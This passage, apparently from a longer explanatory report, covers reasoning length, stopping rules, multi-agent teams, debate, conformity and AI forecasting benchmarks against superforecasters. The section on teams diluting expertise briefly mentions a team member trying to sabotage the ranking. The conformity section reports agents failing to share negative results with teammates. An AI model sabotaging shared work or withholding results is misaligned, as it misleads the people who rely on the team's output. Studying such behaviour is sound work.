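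More reasoning has mostly helped late-2026 models, or at least not hurt them, on tasks not designed to mislead them. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models 125 interactive CAPTCHA puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.4% at its highest, GPT-6 Astra rose from 67.2% to 83.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at around 30%. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), an 85-question visual test, spending nearly 100 times as much on GPT-5.5 raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, while spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 didn't change its score. Those models failed to extract the right details from the image, and reasoning about the wrong details didn't help. Neither test includes Gema and colleagues' counting questions, so the newer models might still fail on those.

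### Right answers that models abandon

A simple calculation shows how extra reasoning can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Suppose that in each further round of reasoning, a model corrects a wrong answer with probability a and abandons a right one with probability b. If its accuracy before the round is A, its accuracy afterwards is

A(1 − b) + (1 − A)a

Accuracy stops changing when A = a/(a + b), which is 67% when a = 10% and b = 5%. A model that starts at 40% improves towards 67%, while one that starts at 95% falls towards it. On the counting questions, Opus 4 began with almost every answer right, so another round could raise its accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot.

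In practice, the chance that a model corrects a wrong answer (a) probably falls over time, because the model finds its most obvious mistakes first. If a drops from 10% to 2% while the chance that it changes a right answer to a wrong one (b) stays at 5%, the level that accuracy approaches drops from 67% to 29%. Accuracy on the same questions can therefore rise at first and fall later.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured this rise and fall in a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, accuracy rose from 41.4% with 2,000 tokens of reasoning to 55.6% with 10,000, then fell to 53.1% with 16,000. At 2,000 tokens, the model abandoned about one right answer for every four wrong ones it corrected. At 16,000, it abandoned nearly three right answers for every wrong one it corrected.

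Newer open models show the pattern too. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeatedly asked six open models for an answer partway through their reasoning. All six kept reasoning well past their peak accuracy, and their final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points lower. The true loss may be smaller, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. Most of the later steps didn't affect whether the answer was correct. None of the six had more than about 32 billion weights, and a stronger model may be better at recognising when it already has the right answer.

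### Longer reasoning and inconsistent mistakes

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by splitting error into squared bias and variance, and calls variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". In the earlier example of estimates with a bias of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, this share would be 400/1,300, or 31%. A share of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a share of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

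Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on multiple-choice questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. Mistakes were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning. Because those questions are also harder, they compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but substantially less consistent.

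Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, made mistakes slightly more consistent. As with the logic puzzles, a larger budget is often useful, even though an answer that happens to run long seems to be a sign of trouble. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets are better at backtracking and correcting errors, but the companies don't publish how these budgets work.

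Averaging answers from extra copies can reduce inconsistent mistakes, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed using groups of up to 32 o4-mini answers to science questions. An agent that acts in the world can rarely average its attempts this way, because it usually can't undo its actions and try again.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones. In another experiment, which trained small models to imitate a search for the lowest point of a curve, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. Variance can therefore make up a growing share of the error even as both shrink.

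All the models Hägele and colleagues tested date from 2025. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that newer models solve the tasks within their reach more consistently, succeeding in a larger share of runs on every benchmark except HealthBench, but they don't show whether the remaining errors are consistent. Hägele and colleagues also didn't test stopping rules. Long and short answers were about equally accurate, so cutting off the longer ones would probably save tokens without making many more answers right.

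### Returning to the same answer

A model can also use extra compute to revise a finished answer several times. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* finds that such revision often gets stuck in what it calls an "attractor", a set of answers that the process rarely leaves. The experiments combined three ways of revising answers with three open models and three sets of mathematics problems and games. On average, 53.8% of runs had reached an attractor by the fourth step, ranging from 23% to 89% across combinations.

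Getting stuck is good when the answer is right. To estimate how often it does harm, the researchers compared pairs of runs in which the same model, given the same question, ended in an attractor both times. In 15.4% of the pairs, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other contained a right one. So in at least 7.7% of attractors, the model was stuck on wrong answers even though it could have found a right one. Since 74.7% of runs ended in an attractor, escaping the bad ones could raise accuracy by about 5.8 percentage points or more.

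Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, asked why independent attempts usually beat repeated revision. They gave competition mathematics and programming problems to Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and several smaller models trained on DeepSeek R1's output. When both methods produced the same number of solutions, independent attempts did better in both subjects.

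Independent attempts may have done better than revision because a vote or tests chose their final answer, while revision submitted the last one. When Gu and colleagues applied the same selection to the revised answers, the gap in programming narrowed but didn't close. Another possible reason was that earlier answers filled up the prompt. To test this, they put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 62.2% to 63.2%.

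The main cause seems to be that a model explores less once it has seen its own answer. In later rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, and its programs became more alike. Qwen3-14B answered one problem with 147 in two successive rounds, in nearly the same words, when the correct answer was 735. Models reasoned for longer in the independent attempts, which each started afresh, so the two methods didn't use equal amounts of reasoning. The gap might be smaller if they had.

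Gu and colleagues finished their work before September 2025, and the attractor experiments didn't include the strongest commercial models. McFadyen and colleagues' more recent runs show that models released as late as March 2026 still repeated themselves. Among failed runs in which the model learned that each answer was wrong, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. On Terminal-Bench the share was 61%, and most of the other failed runs used up their budget. These figures pool all six models. The newest models' success with single long attempts on FrontierMath suggests that they explore more within a run, at least when they can use tools.

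Stopping a stuck run saves compute but leaves the answer wrong. *Towards Better Exploration* tried switching at random between three models during a run, on the theory that one model may move past an answer on which another gets stuck. The share of runs stuck by the fourth step fell by 21.2 percentage points, and the share of problems for which runs found a right answer was 3.3 percentage points higher than with independent attempts. But switching also led runs to abandon right answers, so final accuracy was lower than with the strongest model alone. A schedule that balanced exploring with several models against relying on the strongest one raised final accuracy by a little over 2 points on two of the benchmarks.

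### When to stop

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a stopping rule usually works. At certain points, the software estimates whether the model has reasoned enough to give a good answer. If so, the software inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. Many rules base the estimate on provisional answers. If the provisional answers are B, D, C, C and C, the rule might stop the reasoning at the third C.

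If C is right, the rule saves tokens and removes the risk that the model switches to a wrong answer, but if C is wrong, the model can no longer correct it. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) points out that every such rule will sometimes return a wrong answer to a question the model would have got right by continuing. It also compares trained rules with a fixed token limit, which is harder to beat than the usual baseline of letting the model finish.

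On GPQA, limiting the DeepSeek model to 10,000 tokens instead of 16,000 raises accuracy by 2.5 points and uses up to 37.5% fewer tokens. Limiting it to 4,000 lowers accuracy to 48.2%, which is worse than at 16,000. On those questions, an operator who isn't sure which limit gives the highest accuracy would do better to set it too high than too low.

Finding the peak requires questions with known answers, and the best limit for one subject may be wrong for another. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers* found that the best limit can differ even between two attempts at the same question. A rule based on the reasoning itself could adapt to these differences. *When More Thinking Hurts* combined three warning signs on competition mathematics: hesitant wording, answers that switch back and forth, and falling confidence. When the combined signal was set to catch 80% of the cases in which the model abandoned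 a right answer, about 76% of its warnings were correct.

Strong models adjust the length of their reasoning to some extent. In *TuringSpace*, GPT-6 Astra wrote 2.3 times as much reasoning on the hardest quarter of the puzzles as on the easiest, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 1.8 times as much, while several weaker models hardly varied the length of theirs. GPT-6 Astra used only 319 tokens of reasoning per attempt while Kimi K3 used 24,015, although token counts may miss part of Astra's thinking.

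Rules that stop the reasoning once the answer is stable can't distinguish an attractor from a settled conclusion. Suppose a model's estimate of the chance that a supplier will deliver on time moves from 55% to 68% and then stays at 70% through three more rounds. The rule would end the reasoning there, even if the model had misread the contract in the first round. The company might then do better to spend the rest of its budget on gathering data about the supplier's past deliveries, much as Gema and colleagues' models predicted grades better after being shown some real ones.

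## Whether copies that communicate beat copies that work apart

A copy that misread a contract might correct itself if another copy told it what the contract really said, which can't happen when copies work apart. But copies that communicate can also spread a misreading, and their messages use tokens.

A fair test has to compare copies that communicate with the same number of copies working separately, because a team may beat a single agent only because it makes more attempts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports, for example, that a team of Claude agents outperformed a single agent by 90% on one of Anthropic's research tests, but used 3.75 times as many tokens.

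### Five agents with a shared log

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) ran this fairer test in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. Their teams were made up of identical agents, with no manager or assigned roles. The agents wrote their findings in a shared log and posted measured results on a scoreboard. Each agent had to start with an approach that no teammate had claimed. It could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and it had to keep one variation of its own when it did.

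The main test was ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of it, so Park and colleagues used the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, which left room for improvement. For each of 25 games, they ran 64 agents separately and 20 teams of each size. A group counted as solving a game if any member cleared every level.

| Group size | Best of the separate agents | Team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
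|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The percentages are averages over all 25 games, but the five-agent teams solved only four of them. They solved FT09 every time, LP85 in 65% of trials, and two others in 20% and 15%. FT09 and LP85 account for about 87% of the teams' lead over five separate agents. The model was too weak for most of the unsolved games, though teams reached a higher level on average in 18 of the 25 games.

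The figure of 33 is uncertain because it depends on very few successes. Separate agents never solved LP85, so they could match the teams' average only by solving the other three games more often. The published rates imply that they solved two of those three only once each in 64 trials. With one more success on each, about 21 separate agents would have been enough to match the teams' average.

LP85 is stronger evidence. A lone agent failed 64 times in a row, but its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 4.6%. At that rate, five agents working separately would have a 21% chance of at least one success, far below the teams' 65% success rate.

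Teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. But 33 separate agents used 4.9 times as many tokens as the five-agent team they matched, so extra tokens alone don't explain the team's lead. Separate agents did better at budgets up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent, which Park and colleagues attribute to the overhead of coordinating.

They also varied the number of moves allowed in LP85 and another game, SB26. When five agents had to share the moves that one agent normally gets, the team did worse than a lone agent and never got past the first level of LP85. A lone agent with five times the usual number of moves still never solved SB26, which teams with the same total solved 15% of the time.

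### Building on progress that has been checked

Park and colleagues attribute the gains to what they call "verified progress sharing". Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A needs 1 hour for the first and 5 for the second, while agent B needs 4 and 2. Working apart, each takes 6 hours. If they share results, A finishes the first stage after an hour, both continue from there, and B finishes the second stage 2 hours later, for a total of 3 hours.

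In general, if agent i needs time X_ij for stage j and there are m stages, then

T_apart = min over i of (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

T_team = (min over i of X_i1) + … + (min over i of X_im)

When agents share their progress, the whole team can move to the next stage as soon as one member finishes the current one. An agent working alone has to finish every stage itself, so the advantage of communicating grows with the number of stages. Suppose a task has ten stages, and an agent takes an average of one hour to finish a stage, with the same chance of finishing at every moment. A team of five would complete the task within four hours 99.5% of the time. If the five agents worked separately, at least one would complete it in that time about 4% of the time.

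This model assumes that sharing takes no time, that a check after each stage distinguishes real progress from apparent progress, and that agents keep searching in different ways after they share. If five agents all follow the same idea, they are no faster than one. If only one stage of a task can be checked, the two formulas are identical and sharing brings no advantage.

Park and colleagues' records show agents building on each other's work as they wrote programs to fit irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each tile where it would touch the most filled squares, but its own version ran slowly and barely raised the score. A second agent read the proposal in the log, wrote a faster version and raised the score above 0.90. A third extended the rule to count the walls of the box, and the team finished at 0.945. The best of 60 separate agents reached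 0.883, and the best published score was 0.894. The team was the best of 20 teams of three, so there were 60 agents in each group, but comparing the best runs doesn't show how a typical team would do.

On another task, a team of four agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. The team reduced it to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution. Only one team attempted the task.

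Communicating did not help agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they could check only some of a task's requirements as they worked and the official tests ran afterwards. Teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks. When two agents worked separately, at least one succeeded on 62.4%. The difference is one or two tasks out of 89, so it could easily be chance.

The 62.4% is also a pass@2 score, whereas a team of two submits a single result. An operator choosing at random between two separate attempts would be right 52.5% of the time. Without a good test suite, the team may therefore be the better option, even though it scores below 62.4%.

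### Many small teams or one large one

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested larger groups on 12 automatically scored tasks, from formal proofs to the design of a stiff beam. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, usually for 12 hours. One team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. Ten separate teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

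The explanation is that ten teams of ten benefit from both communication and selection. As in the earlier bell-curve example, picking the best of 100 attempts adds about 2.5 standard deviations to the average, and picking the best of ten still adds about 1.5. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The predicted scores were therefore 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams, and the measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. A single team of 100 can be expected to score only its own average, because there is no other team to choose from.

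That average also stopped rising, and the score fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 members. This fits Naam's expectation of flattening returns better than it fits OpenAI's success with about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. But Wang and colleagues ran no more than two teams of 100 per task. The forum's index also showed such large teams only the newest and unread posts, so scores might have peaked at a different team size with a better forum.

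With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, groups of teams consistently led on only three of eight tasks. On the easier tasks, single agents already came close to the best possible score.

Agents that communicate can also stall. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four communicating agents had stopped making progress on a programming-contest problem, and 30 more proposals from each raised the score by only 1.4%. When the researchers deleted everything except the best solution and restarted all four agents from it, the score rose by 9.2%. The same treatment raised the best score of four separate agents by 7.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the fresh start rather than from communication, though there were three runs of each kind and the results varied widely.

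### A search for software flaws

The search for software flaws is easy to divide among agents, and other agents can check each reported flaw. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects and coordinated through a forum. When they ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that ran on the same model but worked separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

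Overall, the group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the separate agents used about 310,000. But the separate agents were told to search particular parts of each project, while the group could look anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside those parts. In the parts that both searched, Anthropic found that the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage may therefore come mostly from its freedom to look where flaws were easy to find. Separate agents with the same freedom might have done as well, or they might all have searched the same places, a problem that a forum helps to prevent.

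The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. An operator who can run both methods would therefore miss fewer flaws by using both.

### Debate between copies

In a debate, several copies answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, usually for a few rounds. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much the discussion adds to a simple vote on the first answers. They used groups of five copies, seven sets of questions and three kinds of debate.

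| Model | One agent | Best kind of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

They also give a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. Suppose an agent's belief is like an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 60%. It hears an answer from another copy with the same belief and adds a matching ball. The new ball is for the right answer with probability 60%, which raises the agent's belief in that answer to 4/6, and for the wrong one with probability 40%, which lowers it to 3/6. The expected belief afterwards is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 60%, the same as before. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

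Debate can make a vote less accurate even if it leaves the average agent's accuracy unchanged. If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time. In practice, debate sometimes did worse than a single agent. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 81% alone and 99% with a vote, but only 67% after five rounds of the most open kind of debate.

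In the urn model, a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. That may be nearly true of small models exchanging short answers, but a valid proof ought to convince more readers than an invalid one. Choi and colleagues gave right answers an advantage by using the answer key to stop any agent from abandoning one, and accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. The score board in Park and colleagues' experiment gave good solutions a similar advantage without an answer key.

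### When a group dilutes what one member knows

One of the best reasons for agents to talk is that they may know different things, but a debate among copies that have all read the same question leaves this out. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of four the experts' reasoning for a survival exercise, in which the team had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire. The team's ranking had 56% more error than the informed agent's own, and 59% more when the researchers told the team whom to trust. Transcripts from a similar exercise show that the teams lost accuracy by compromising. When the informed agent refused to move an item up the list, a teammate proposed a position in between, and teams that compromised more did worse.

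The problem grew as teams went from two members to four and then eight. One advantage of compromise was that a member trying to sabotage the ranking also had little influence. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are weak by late-2026 standards.

Pappu and colleagues also put together teams of different, mostly stronger models and gave them 100 problems from each of five benchmarks:

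| Benchmark | Best member alone | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's headline figure, a shortfall of 6% to 41%, compares the team with the last column, which no real method could be sure of reaching. The team did clearly worse than its best member only on MATH-500. When told which member to trust on each question, the team beat its best member on four of the five tests. But the researchers chose whom to name using the models' actual results, which an operator wouldn't have for a new question.

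Anthropic ran a related test in which groups of four copies chose between two options. All four copies had the same shared facts, which favoured the wrong option. Each copy also had private facts, which favoured the right option when the group combined them. With most models, the groups chose the right option only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin flip, because the shared facts misled them. Groups of Mythos 5 were the exception and chose it about 85% of the time. A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time.

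### Conformity

Copies can make the same bad decision without communicating, because they share the same weights. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their separate versions of a project the same name. When copies do communicate, one agent's poor choice can also spread to the others, and each new supporter makes it look better founded than it is. Their agreement is weak evidence that the choice is good, because much of it comes from a single judgement.

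*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) found that agents' solutions became more alike after one round of reading each other's complete work. This did little harm to copies of one model, probably because they had little variety to lose, and their performance rose slightly on average. Teams of different models, which had more variety to lose, usually did worse. In *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026), five agents working separately to find a scientific law typically tried 8.5 distinct forms of equation per problem. Communicating agents tried 7, 5 or 2, depending on who could read whose work.

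Stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) found that agents that reasoned more tended to crowd onto the paths that looked most informative, which reduced the benefit of communication. They also often failed to report negative results that could have saved teammates from repeating a failed experiment.

### Task structure, feedback and budget

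*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with equal token budgets for single agents and teams. Across all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, but the results varied enormously.

On financial analysis, teams with a manager raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could study official filings while another read the news, and the manager combined their findings. On PlanCraft, a test of crafting in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three steps. Teams split these steps into unnecessary jobs and spent tokens on messages about them.

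Park and colleagues' games are sequential too, yet teams did much better there. Their formula suggests why. A team finishes each step when its fastest agent does, so if every agent needs a minute per step, several agents are no faster than one. A team gains when each step is a difficult search that one member may finish early. Discovering the rules of an unfamiliar game involves a great deal more of this search than crafting from a known recipe, which needs hardly any.

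The token budgets also differed greatly. Kim and colleagues' trials used about 4,800 tokens on average, whereas Park and colleagues' teams did worse than separate agents at budgets of up to about 400,000 tokens per agent. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but Kim and colleagues' teams may often have run out of tokens before communication could help. A manager may also be better suited to work that splits into known parts than to open-ended search. When Wang and colleagues replaced the shared forum with a manager, teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks compared, partly because workers had to wait for instructions.

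Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on two software tests. It makes sense that a strong agent has less to gain, but the exact threshold deserves little weight. On office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, a team of debating agents still raised the success rate to 66.4%. The threshold also comes from an estimated interaction between team size and single-agent accuracy, which was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for having only six benchmarks.

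Feedback probably explains most of the remaining disagreement. Neither the debaters nor the teams that diluted their best member's knowledge had an outside check on their answers, so agents could only weigh one opinion against another. In the games and the packing problem, a cleared level or a higher score showed which approach was better. Ann and colleagues saw the same difference between two problems. In one, items had to fit a weight limit, so a critic could easily spot an overweight selection, and debate among different models produced a valid solution in all ten runs. In the other, the rule violation was hard to find, and debate among different models produced no valid solutions, compared with six out of ten for copies of one model.

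A team of copies forecasting whether a supplier will deliver on time falls between these cases. One copy may find that the supplier missed its last two deadlines, and the others can confirm this in the records before they use it. If the copies only tell each other that they put the chance at 70%, they have nothing to confirm, and the urn model suggests that averaging their first estimates would work about as well as communicating.

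## Whether more training makes judgement reliably better

Copies of an AI system gain little from discussing a forecast that none of them can check, so they need to start with a good estimate. The quality of that estimate depends largely on training. Psychologists have studied for decades whether practice improves people's judgement. It makes some professionals much better judges but makes others only more confident.

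### When practice helps people

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a paper on when to trust expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses who made good decisions quickly, while Kahneman was known for documenting the errors of confident professionals. They agreed that intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular, so that cues the expert can notice predict what will happen, and when the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse who suspects an infection in a newborn meets both conditions, because the signs recur from baby to baby and a test soon shows whether the nurse was right. Someone who picks shares gets plenty of practice but finds few reliable cues, because other traders have usually acted on them already.

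A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker bets often lose, but the odds stay the same from one game to the next, so players can learn them.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s, deep disagreements among respected cold war analysts made the psychologist Philip Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock then collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts. In 2005 he reported that experience and credentials made very little difference to accuracy, and that simple rules such as extending the latest trend did better than most of the experts.

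Practice with scoring improved forecasts in a tournament that Tetlock and colleagues started in 2011. Volunteers received Brier scores for their forecasts, and about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%. The best 2% or so were called superforecasters.

Feedback on forecasts is weak as well as slow. Suppose each event in a series has a true probability of 70%, and one analyst always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better analyst's Brier score is lower by only 0.01 on average, but on a single question luck typically moves the difference by about 0.09. The gap takes more than 300 questions to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. An analyst who makes 20 such forecasts a year would need more than 15 years to learn which forecast was better.

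### Which conditions AI training meets

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because the rules don't change and a checker marks each attempt within seconds. Small machine-learning experiments nearly meet them, since results arrive within hours.

In pre-training, a model gets feedback after every token, but that feedback depends on what people wrote, not on whether they were right. A model trained on 30 years of political commentary learns how pundits sound when they are sure, which does little to improve its judgement if the pundits forecast no better than Tetlock's experts.

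Forecasting partly meets the conditions. Some events follow regular patterns, and every question eventually has an answer. A model can also practise on thousands of old questions in a day, which people can't do, instead of waiting for new ones to resolve. But if its training text or search results include articles from after the event, the model may have read the answers, and a high score may only measure memory.

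Business strategy and the choice of a research programme meet neither condition well, because comparable cases are rare and results take years.

### Forecasts against superforecasters

ForecastBench avoids leaked answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Its dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and its market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Superforecasters provided the human baseline in 2024. Because they and the latest models answered entirely different questions, the benchmark adjusts every Brier score for question difficulty.

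The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Over the previous year, the median member of the public had fallen from second place, behind the superforecasters, to 22nd.

A few months later, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, compared two generations of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had scored 0.117, and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters still led by 0.017, which implies a score of 0.085. They had made no new forecasts since October's report, so their score presumably changed because more questions had resolved and the estimates of difficulty had shifted.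 Their score's change of 0.004 is about a quarter of the models' improvement over the year, so small differences between reports mean little.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the difference between the best systems and the superforecasters was no longer statistically significant. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from the startup Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

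ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. The index is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, so a forecaster with an index of 69% typically misses by about 31 percentage points. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a company blog post, put the superforecasters at 69.3% and its own model, Foresight-v3, in fourth place at 67.7%.

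With a p-value of 0.14, the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either. There is also little human data on market questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the market scores, counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, and the overall score gives those 57 the same total weight as their 521 dataset questions. By the earlier calculation, 57 questions would rarely be enough to distinguish an analyst who says 70% from one who says 60%.

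Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline was collected once, in July 2024, from individuals who worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster adds that because new AI systems enter every two weeks, some would eventually pass the human baseline by luck.

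### What a market price hides

For market questions, a system can start from the current price. If the price is 80% and the system simply forecasts 80%, it gets the market's accuracy without using any judgement. Bastani and colleagues describe how Cassi's system compared its forecast with the price and had a model reassess the forecast whenever the two differed significantly. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap between the best systems and superforecasters at the time.

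In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) therefore measured how much a model's forecast adds for someone who already knows the price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, models added almost nothing, and the amount did not rise as models grew. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though only one round of their forecasts was available. The preprint comes from a small firm and predates the July results, but the distinction between what a model adds and what the price already provides matters to anyone who wants to use the forecasts. For example, a company asking whether its own supplier will deliver on time has no market price to start from.

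Metaculus, a forecasting platform, hides its professionals' forecasts from the AI systems it compares them with. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of the ten best bots, as a team, against ten professionals:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
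| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals were equally accurate. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the gap was tiny and could easily have been due to chance, though individual professionals still took the top four places.

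The bots' scores did not improve for a year, and then nearly the whole gap closed between two tournaments. Better training probably explains much of that jump, but better software around the models may also explain much of it. Metaculus also runs dozens of models on one shared prompt with the same news service, which holds the software fixed. The best of these bots had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament, but none did in spring 2026. The winning bot gathered evidence through several research tools before it forecast. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, such software choices make a much larger difference than the choice of model among developers who all use frontier models.

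Newer models didn't always get higher forecasting scores on the shared prompt either. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 and GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, both at the high reasoning setting, while the older o3 scored 8.5. The uncertainty is about 4 points either way, so GPT-5.2 may well be as good as GPT-5.1.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he also cites a public contest in which bots held five of the top ten places in August. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, regards the traditional questions as largely settled and asks how far the models' success extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions about how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Managers often ask conditional questions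 when choosing between options. These questions are harder to score because only one of the two conditions comes about.

### Training on resolved questions

A developer who trains a model on old forecasting questions has to choose what to reward. Suppose the model believes an event has a 70% chance. If training rewards only being on the right side of 50%, the model gains nothing by saying 70% instead of 99%, and its probabilities can drift towards the extremes. With the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. The expected penalty is lowest when the model states what it believes, so training on this score should improve calibration along with accuracy.

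In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-weight model on questions from a prediction market. The model matched or exceeded the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a much stronger model in general, and was far better calibrated. This kind of training can therefore work despite delayed and noisy feedback, at least when there are thousands of past questions. The gain in calibration may matter less for newer models. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it didn't correct its probabilities afterwards because current models were already broadly well calibrated.

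### Which research proposal is better

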